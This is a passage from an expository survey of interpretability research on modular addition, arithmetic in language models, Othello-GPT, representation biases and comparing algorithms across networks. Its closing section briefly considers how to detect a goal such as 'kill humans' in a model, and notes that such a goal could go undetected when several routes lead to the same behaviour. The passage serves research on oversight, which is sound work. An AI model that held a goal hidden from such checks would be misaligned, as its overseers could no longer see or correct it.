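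For $n=66$ and $f=11$, $\cos\theta_x$ stays the same when $x$ grows by 6, so a neuron with this frequency responds equally to every member of the coset 0, 6, 12, …, 60. The prime $n=67$ has no such cosets, but $\cos\theta_x$ still hardly changes when $x$ grows by 6, since $\cos(2\pi\cdot66/67)\approx0.996$. A neuron that responds to 0 therefore responds almost as strongly to 6 and to 61, which is 6 below 0 modulo 67. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*, and the whole procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each frequency gives higher logits to one approximate coset that contains the answer, and the summed logits are highest where these approximate cosets overlap.

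The group also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network adds up $m$ cosine logits with randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n=59$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five random frequencies give a lead of more than 0.5 at least nine times out of ten. The single frequency $f=1$ gives a lead of 0.0057. The required number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with $n$, as did the number in trained networks.

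Two results support the account. Replacing first-layer neurons with the waves fitted to them rarely reduced accuracy. For $n=66$, networks also tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, as expected if they approximate the theorem. However, one-layer MLPs without trainable embeddings learn all $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ frequencies, and the researchers don't know why adding embeddings or depth changes this.

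### The same disc in both kinds of network

The Clock and the Pizza can be two ways of filling in the same template. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (December 2025) argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that trained networks do not differ even in how they fill it in. All five people who wrote the remainder-theorem paper also worked on this one, so it is not independent confirmation.

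The argument starts from the finding that the input to a first-layer neuron is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If both waves have the same phase $\phi$, then

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi)=(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi.$$

The two brackets are the coordinates of the vector $E_a+E_b$. The inputs to all neurons that share this frequency depend only on these two numbers, and over all pairs $(a,b)$ they form a flat disc, which is the Pizza's geometry. If the phases of the two waves are independent, the inputs depend on all four coordinates of $E_a$ and $E_b$ and form a torus, the surface of a ring, with one angle for $a$ and one for $b$. Neither shape is the Clock's circle, on which each point represents a sum.

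The group examined four architectures, including Zhong and colleagues' two transformers. In both the downloaded "Clock" network and the "Pizza" network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency, and the points formed the same disc. A network that adds the embeddings before its MLP also had a disc, while one that places them side by side had a torus, with about 25% of the variance in each of four components. Statistics from hundreds of other networks were similar. The group concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

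The disc in the constant-attention network is expected, because such attention passes on little more than a sum of the two embeddings. The result for trainable attention is more important, since people had thought those networks multiplied. But the remaining 1% of the variance may matter, since the J-lens experiments showed that a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. The researchers note that in networks with trainable attention, some first-layer neurons also contain a term that depends on the sum $a+b$, as multiplication would produce. They describe attention there as a weak nonlinearity.

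The older tests also show a difference between the two kinds of transformer. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separates them, but the distributions of gradient symmetricity differ by 0.78 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, compared with 0.97 between trainable attention and simple addition of the embeddings. The group writes that the two transformers are very close under all metrics, but labels this difference very strong in its own table. The evidence for a shared disc is stronger than the evidence that trainable attention adds no multiplication.

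### When are two procedures the same algorithm?

The answer depends on how detailed a description we use:

| Description | Constant attention | Trainable attention | Embeddings side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | $a+b$ modulo $n$ | the same | the same |
| Overall template | a few frequencies that jointly single out the answer | the same | the same |
| Shape of first-layer inputs | disc | disc | torus |
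| Gradient symmetricity | high | varies widely | low |

All the networks are alike in the first two rows. The third row separates the torus from the disc, and the fourth suggests that the two transformers differ. If we described the networks by their individual weights, each would have its own algorithm.

McCracken and colleagues defend the coarse description by comparing it to breadth-first search, which explores a map by visiting all the nearest places before those further away. Breadth-first search is the same algorithm whichever data structure a programmer uses to store the places still to visit. The comparison is reasonable, and the template is informative because it rules out a lookup table and a procedure that adds lengths along a line. But it doesn't specify how the network combines $a$ with $b$, which is what Zhong and colleagues were asking. McCracken's group places the template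 on Marr's computational level. It seems to belong on the middle level, as a coarse description, because it describes the representations and how they jointly determine the answer, as well as the function the network computes.

Interventions offer a more precise criterion, as they did for the three XOR networks. Two procedures differ, at a given level of detail, if some permitted intervention should have different effects under each. Suppose a network uses a single circle with $f=1$, and we copy its representation of the sum from a source input into a run on another input. The sources (15, 15) and (0, 30) both sum to 30. If the network runs the Clock, they supply the same point, so copying from either should have the same effect. If it runs the Pizza, they supply midpoints at distances of 1 and 0.03 from the centre, so the output should be far less confident after copying from (0, 30).

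The top answer should be 30 in every case, so interchange intervention accuracy, which counts only top answers, would be perfect for both procedures. An alignment test based on it could not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza unless the high-level causal model also predicted the sizes of the logits. Whether the model should predict them depends on the purpose of the interpretation. Predicting which answers will change when a company stores the weights less precisely requires the Pizza's factor, but the template may be enough for judging whether a finding carries over to another network.

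### Addition in language models

Language models add ordinary numbers, with no modulus, and they learned to do so from text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ approximately as a linear function of

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]\quad\text{with } T=2,5,10,100.$$

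Each period $T$ gives a circle, and the first entry adds a straight line. With only one period, the numbers would lie on a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix. The circle for $T=10$ encodes the last digit, and the circle for $T=2$ encodes whether the number is even.

They tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a problem whose first number was not $a$, then replaced its activation for that number with either the real activation for $a$ or an approximation of it. The real activation raised the logit of $a+b$ by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, a general-purpose compression with the same number of components by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The general-purpose compression did better than the helix on multiplication by 1.5 and integer division, so the models may also represent numbers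 in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then proposed that the models add with the Clock. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, bring the helices of $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14–18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs read the answer from it. The evidence for the order of these steps is good, but calling the method a Clock also implies that the models add angles. For the other two models, Kantamneni and Tegmark rely mainly on a helix for $a+b$ fitting the activations at the last token. The Pizza also ends with a point at the angle of $a+b$, and a lookup table could too. The fit therefore shows that the models represent the sum, but not whether they obtained it by adding angles.

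A rival account denies that there is any such procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics" in which individual neurons implement separate rules that together often produce the right answer. One rule might favour answers between 80 and 90, and another might favour answers that end in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues gave a third description in 2025, based on attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, they traced two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. This method differs from adding column by column with a carry.

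### Months that become numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the most detailed recent study, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how a language model adds when it could do so on a circle of the right size. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?", and similar ones about weekdays and hours. Earlier work had shown that the model represents months and weekdays in circles, so an obvious hypothesis was that it rotates six months around the circle from August to reach February.

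Instead, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. Using distributed alignment search, the group could swap the month and the offset separately, with an accuracy above 95%, just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, swapping the month worked far less well, while swapping the answer worked nearly every time. The rotation hypothesis would require a circle of answer months at that position in layer 18, but the circle did not appear there until layers 22–25.

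Patching between tasks gave more direct evidence. Inserting the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Inserting the result of a month question into an addition problem made the model output the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March. Even month questions that the model answers incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", supplied the correct sum (30 here) in 63% of the swaps, so the mistake often comes from converting the sum to a month and not from the addition.

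About 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP, 28 in all, do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, and each group computes the remainder when the sum is divided by its period. For 18 + 4, the period-5 neurons write vectors whose sum points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Switching off only the two period-2 neurons made the model more likely to give neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity.

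### Which accounts conflict

The helix account and the bag of heuristics conflict as stated, since they concern much the same models and can't both be right about whether those models add by a single procedure. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that part of the conflict comes from describing the models at different levels of detail. One neuron they studied fires only when both numbers are even, which looks like a separate rule. But the neurons with the same period jointly produce a vector at the correct angle, which looks like one step of an algorithm. A list of what each neuron responds to wouldn't show this. The result covers 28 neurons in one layer of one model, so it doesn't show that the rules in other layers or models also fit together this way.

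The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be compatible with the helix. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, and the helix contains a circle for that. Its straight line and its circle for $T=100$ could supply the rough size. However, the studies examined different models with different units of analysis, and nobody has shown that the paths correspond to these parts of the helix. The two accounts would conflict if Haiku retrieved the last digit from a stored table and the other models calculated it by rotation.

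Feucht and colleagues agree with Kantamneni and Tegmark that Llama 3.1 8B uses circles based on the decimal system, but whether it adds with the Clock is still uncertain. Every neuron in this model's MLPs multiplies two signals, so the model can perform the multiplication that the Clock needs. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal mainly from $a$ and the other mainly from $b$, as multiplying a function of $a$ by a function of $b$ requires. In ordinary addition, both signals depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, and the role of the multiplication is harder to determine.

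The finding about months doesn't contradict the accounts of small networks either. Those networks trained only on addition modulo one number, so they needed only circles of that size. Llama had to learn ordinary addition anyway, and it apparently reuses that ability for months. When Feucht and colleagues asked the model directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24, it did badly, although it named the right weekday 92% of the time for offsets of up to a week. They did not investigate how it converts 14 into February.

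## Whether one kind of interpretation can be inferred from the other

Researchers agreed that modular-addition networks represent numbers as points on circles well before they agreed on how the networks use those circles, so in this case knowing the representation was not enough to identify the algorithm. But the proposed algorithms were similar, and the task was very small. Othello-GPT is a stronger case because it represents a whole game board, and anyone who knows the rules can guess how a program would use it.

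### A board that nobody showed the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs of their own colour on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of moves. Each square was represented by an arbitrary token, and the training data did not describe the board, the discs or their colours.

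After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A copy trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

The group then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or more they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network but still about 25% on the random one. The random network is an important control because a nonlinear probe could work out part of the board from the moves by itself.

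To test whether the model uses the board, the group flipped one disc in the representation. They changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded the new board, and they repeated the edit in each later layer because the model otherwise tended to restore the original disc. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the moves that are legal on the edited board. The average number of errors per position was 0.12 with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without.

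Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the model linearly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes for this property were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for black and white. To see why, let $m$ be 1 if the disc on an occupied square is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $t$ be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc is black exactly when $mt=1$. A linear probe can weigh $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them, so when the model encodes "mine" linearly, its encoding of "black" is nonlinear. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations also changed the model's predictions as reliably as gradient descent had, with 0.10 errors per position.

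### From moves to board, and from board to moves

These results show that the model represents the board and uses that representation, but not how it computes the board from the moves or the legal moves from the board.

A person would work out the state of an Othello board by replaying the game one move at a time. The discs a move flips depend on all the flips before it, and Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60, to replay the game this way. The model has only eight layers, so it doesn't compute the board state in the most obvious way, and no probe for the board state could have shown this.

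The group found much of the procedure for identifying empty squares. A square is occupied once its token has appeared, and attention heads in the first layer copy this information from earlier moves to the current position. A linear probe for emptiness was 76.8% accurate just before those heads and 98.9% just after.

The colours of the discs are harder. A 2024 analysis concluded that the model probably has no single compact procedure for them and instead adds up many local rules, a "bag of heuristics" like the one other researchers proposed for arithmetic. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the rules. If somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a certain neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't depend on who occupies B4 and C4, or on whether a disc at D4 closes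 the line, so it is sometimes wrong and other parts of the model have to correct it.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each MLP neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the group replaced well-predicted neurons with their trees, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

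They also ran a more specific test. The same move can be legal because of a line along a diagonal or because of a line along a row. For each square, the group chose two such patterns and switched off the neurons whose trees respond to one of them. They then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other one did. The results for the 48 squares away from the centre were:

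| The move's probability fell below | Pattern with its neurons off | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The trees describe roughly what the neurons do. But in about two thirds of the cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so these neurons can't be the model's only way to recognise the pattern. Some of the gap may come from the trees themselves, because a tree with four questions can't fully describe a line of three opposing discs, which requires five conditions.

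Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appears in an earlier layer of the model than the complete board does, and more often as the board fills up. They suspect that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the model apparently uses this representation but also has other ways to find legal moves.

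The probes and interventions were not enough to infer the model's algorithm. An inference from them that the model replays the game, completes the board and then applies the rules of Othello would have been wrong about the first step and only partly right about the rest. The semantic finding still helped greatly in the search for the algorithm, because the trees test whether a square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". If they had used black and white instead, each rule would have needed a second version for the other player.

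A bag of rules is arguably an algorithm too. Many of the rules for legal moves are the same pattern applied to different squares and directions, so a short program could list them all. A network with exactly those rules would apply the textbook definition of a legal move to all squares at once. This argument is weaker for the rules that compute the board state, because the rule about A4 does not carry over to other parts of the board, according to the 2024 analysis.

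### Strong signals and important ones

With Othello, researchers knew to look for a board. Researchers who don't know what to look for often start with whatever stands out in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that this gives a distorted picture of what a network computes.

They describe a small network trained to classify each input by two properties, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, even on new inputs. A single linear step computes both answers from the last hidden layer, where the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Even the neurons that carried information about the hard property varied mostly with the easy one.

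Variance and importance can differ even in a layer with two units. Suppose the first unit is 3 or −3 depending on the easy property, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. If the two properties are independent and each value is equally common, the units have variances of 9 and 1, so the easy property explains 90% of the total variance. But with output weights of 1/3 and 1, each unit contributes 1 or −1 to its output, and the network predicts both properties equally well.

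Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, so it would return the easy property first and might never return the hard one. Sparse autoencoders probably have a similar weakness, because leaving out a weak feature adds little to their reconstruction error.

Comparisons between networks can go wrong for the same reason. Representational similarity analysis measures how alike a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then checks whether the same pairs are alike in another network. By this measure, networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar to one another. In a version with several tasks at once, networks trained on hard tasks resembled networks trained on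 easier ones more than they resembled each other.

Lampinen and colleagues give two reasons. One is that networks tend to learn easy properties first, and properties learned first take up more of the variance. When they trained the hard property first, the gap in variance shrank but did not close. The other is that a nonlinear function can have several encodings that no linear map can convert into one another.

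The XOR networks from earlier illustrate this if each keeps only the units it uses. Network P then keeps $s$ and $t$, which have the same values for the inputs (0,1) and (1,0). Network Q keeps $u$ and $v$, which have the same values for (0,0) and (1,1). Both networks compute XOR, but each discards a distinction that the other preserves, so not even a nonlinear map can convert either encoding into the other.

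The group also answers some likely objections, including that "bias" is the wrong word because the differences in variance reflect real differences between the properties. For example, the differences in variance affect how far one has to push the activations to change an answer. The group sympathises, but replies that the usual analyses mislead people whatever we call the cause.

Interventions can confirm that the easy property matters, but they may not expose the mistake, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same variance-driven methods. Ignoring variance would not help, since many of the weak directions are noise. The group recommends describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible. If a network answers two questions and the strongest signals account for only one, the explanation is incomplete. This is good advice for a small classifier but difficult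 to follow with a language model, whose behaviour nobody can list in full.

The last step of the network in this experiment is linear, so a linear probe could have found the hard property if someone had thought to look for it. The argument is therefore stronger against exploring activations without a hypothesis than against probing for a named property.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, to show how weakly representation and computation can be related. A very simple scheme encrypts a number $x$ as the remainder of $x^3$ after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying these gives $8\times31=248$, which leaves a remainder of 17. Since $8^3=512$ also leaves a remainder of 17, this is the encrypted form of 8, the product of 2 and 4. This toy scheme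 only handles multiplication and is easy to break. Serious schemes can carry out any calculation made of additions and multiplications, and somebody without the key can learn nothing from the encrypted values.

A network that used homomorphic encryption would compute with certain numbers at every step, but an ordinary probe for them would fail. So a failed probe can't prove that a network doesn't compute with a property. The group admits that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and suggests that similar limits may push trained networks towards simpler formats. Othello-GPT is an encouraging example, because it learned a linear code for the board although nothing in the training data required one.

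More generally, different networks often arrive at similar representations. The group considers two explanations. Learning and efficiency may leave networks only a few good options, in which case similar representations are informative about what the networks compute. Alternatively, the easiest properties may dominate every network's activations, in which case similar representations provide little information about the rest of what the networks compute.

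### Telling algorithms apart by their representations

There is also evidence that representations can reveal differences between algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, published in March 2026, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try to tell whether two networks run the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, so they compare groups of networks instead of single ones.

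To produce a group, they can take one network and alter the parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. If we call members of the same group siblings, the test asks whether a network is closer to a sibling than to a member of the other group. "Closer" means that a linear map can convert one network's activations into the other's with less error. Let $p_1$ be the share of comparisons in which a member of the first group is at least as close to its sibling, and $p_2$ the same share for the second group. The *congruity* of the two groups is

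$$C=1-|p_1+p_2-1|.$$

If both groups run the same algorithm, siblings should be closer only about half the time, which gives a congruity near 1. If the algorithms differ and siblings are always closer, both shares are 1 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, one of them by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any count occurs twice. The researchers compiled the procedures into transformers and trained 100 variants of each, with two to six layers.

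Variants of the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score both distinguished the procedures and reflected how similar they were.

They also compared GPT-2 with Pythia on the task of naming the indirect object. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them.

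This evidence contradicts Lampinen and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. The hand-written procedures were a favourable case, because Sun and Toneva trained the variants to keep the variables of the original program. Swapping the activations for a variable had to have the same effect as changing it in the program. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and details of their architecture, not only in their circuits, and any of these differences could lower the score. Comparing models from the same family that have different circuits would be a better test.

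Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. GPT-2's circuit for naming parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48 with its general next-token prediction, slightly higher than the average congruity among the four sorting procedures. It's not obvious what these two comparisons have in common.

The formula can also give a high score for the wrong reason. Congruity is 1 when $p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$, the same as when both shares are 1/2. The shares could be 1 and 0 if the first group were tightly clustered and the second scattered widely around it. Each member of the first group would be closest to its siblings, while each member of the second would be closer to the first group than to its own siblings. A study that uses congruity should therefore report the two shares separately.

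In their original form, the XOR networks P, Q and R have identical hidden activations, so comparing them directly would reveal no difference. But P uses only $s$ and $t$, so its siblings would keep these two units and vary $u$ and $v$, while Q's siblings would do the opposite. Congruity should therefore distinguish P from Q, but it could not distinguish Q from R, because Q and R both use $u$ and $v$ and differ only in whether the next step adds them or takes the larger one.

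So congruity can distinguish algorithms that use different intermediate values, as sorting and counting do, but not algorithms that perform different operations on the same values. It also depends on more than representations, because to produce the siblings, someone has to either intervene on the network to find which parts it uses or train the variants to fit a known program.

### What the theorems require

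Sun and Toneva also prove theorems that relate the two kinds of similarity. Let $D$ be the distance between two interpretations, measured between their sets of implementations, and let $d$ be the distance between the representations of two networks. Then

$$D\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta.$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation, $\Delta$ is an upper bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ, and $\omega$ is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the representations. The numbers $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are upper bounds on the error in linearly mapping a layer's activations to the network's output, or the output back to the activations.

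Similar representations therefore guarantee similar interpretations only if all the other terms are small. For $\kappa$ to be small, all implementations of an interpretation must be much alike, but a useful interpretation often covers many different networks. A small $\omega$ means that the representations reflect the differences that matter between circuits, which Lampinen and colleagues doubt.

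The converse theorem is supposed to show that very different representations imply different interpretations:

$$D\ge\frac{d-(\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{L+1},$$

where $L$ limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the representations. But a lemma in the appendix of the same paper says that $d\le\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$. The right-hand side is then never above zero, and since no distance is negative, the theorem rules nothing out.

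The lemma follows from the definition of a representation. If any layer can be mapped to the output and the output can be mapped back to any layer, then a layer of one network can be mapped to a layer of the other through their similar outputs. Two networks with nearly the same outputs must then have nearly the same representations, even if their algorithms differ. The definition also fits the list task poorly, because a yes-or-no output doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct a sorted list, so the errors $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must be large there. The case for telling algorithms apart by their representations therefore depends on the experiments.

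### From operations to what they are about

If representing a property requires using it, a semantic claim implies that a later operation reads the property and that this affects the output. One might then hope that a full account of the network's operations would also show what it represents.

Knowing a model's operations can at least suggest which semantic interpretations to try. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves. A researcher who had discovered these heads first would have had good reason to try labeling pieces "mine" and "yours" before trying black and white.

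The encryption example shows that knowing the operations is not enough to know what the numbers represent. A computer that multiplies 8 by 31 and takes the remainder after division by 33 performs the same operations whether these are ordinary numbers or the encrypted forms of 2 and 4. Even if you knew every step, you would also have to know where the numbers came from, or how someone will read the result, to tell which they are. We usually know a neural network's inputs and what its outputs mean, which leaves much less ambiguity, but this knowledge doesn't come from the description of the operations.

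### Beliefs and goals

Chalmers points out that a list of active concepts doesn't show what a system believes or aims at. This raises a harder version of the problem, which is whether a description of the processing would show it.

In a simple case it would. Suppose a thermostat stores a measured temperature of 18 degrees and a target of 21, and heats in proportion to

$$\text{target}-\text{measurement}.$$

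A list of the temperatures a thermostat represents would contain 18 and 21 but not show which is the measurement and which is the target. Raising the stored measurement by one degree makes the thermostat heat less, while raising the stored target by one degree makes it heat more. The stored measurement also changes when somebody opens a window, but the target does not. A number that reduces heating when it goes up could be a measured temperature or a setting for saving energy, so telling them apart reliably requires checking both the causes and the effects of a state.

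By this test, Othello-GPT's board is more like a measurement than a target. A new move updates it, and editing it changes which moves the model predicts as legal. A network that plays to win could represent both the current board and a target position that it selects moves to reach. A probe for "C4 is mine" might respond to either. Inserting "C4 is mine" into the current board should make the network treat moves that depend on C4 as legal and stop selecting moves to capture it. Inserting it into the target position should make the network more likely to select moves that help capture C4. An opponent's move that flips C4 should change the current board at once, but not necessarily the target.

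It's easy to attribute a goal to a real network too soon. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on random games and another on about 112,000 championship games, then measured how much each square of the represented board affected a predicted move. In the model trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal, but in the championship model many others mattered too.

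Both models represent the board, and the championship model clearly uses its representation for more than checking which moves are legal. But it might only have learned which patterns usually come before an expert's move, without aiming to win. To support the claim that it has a goal, a researcher would have to find a step that evaluates the positions a move could lead to, then change the evaluation and see whether the model chooses another move.

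Language models make this harder because they can represent a proposition in many ways without believing it or aiming at it. "Kill humans" might be the goal of a character in a story, part of a quotation, or something the model is about to refuse to do. If it is a character's goal, changing the representation should affect what the character does next but not the advice the model gives outside the story. Establishing this takes more than one experiment, because swapping *Spanish* for *French* changed what Claude did in some tasks and not in others. If a model has several routes to the same behaviour, as Othello-GPT seems to in the endgame, a researcher could also remove one representation of a goal, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the model never had the goal.
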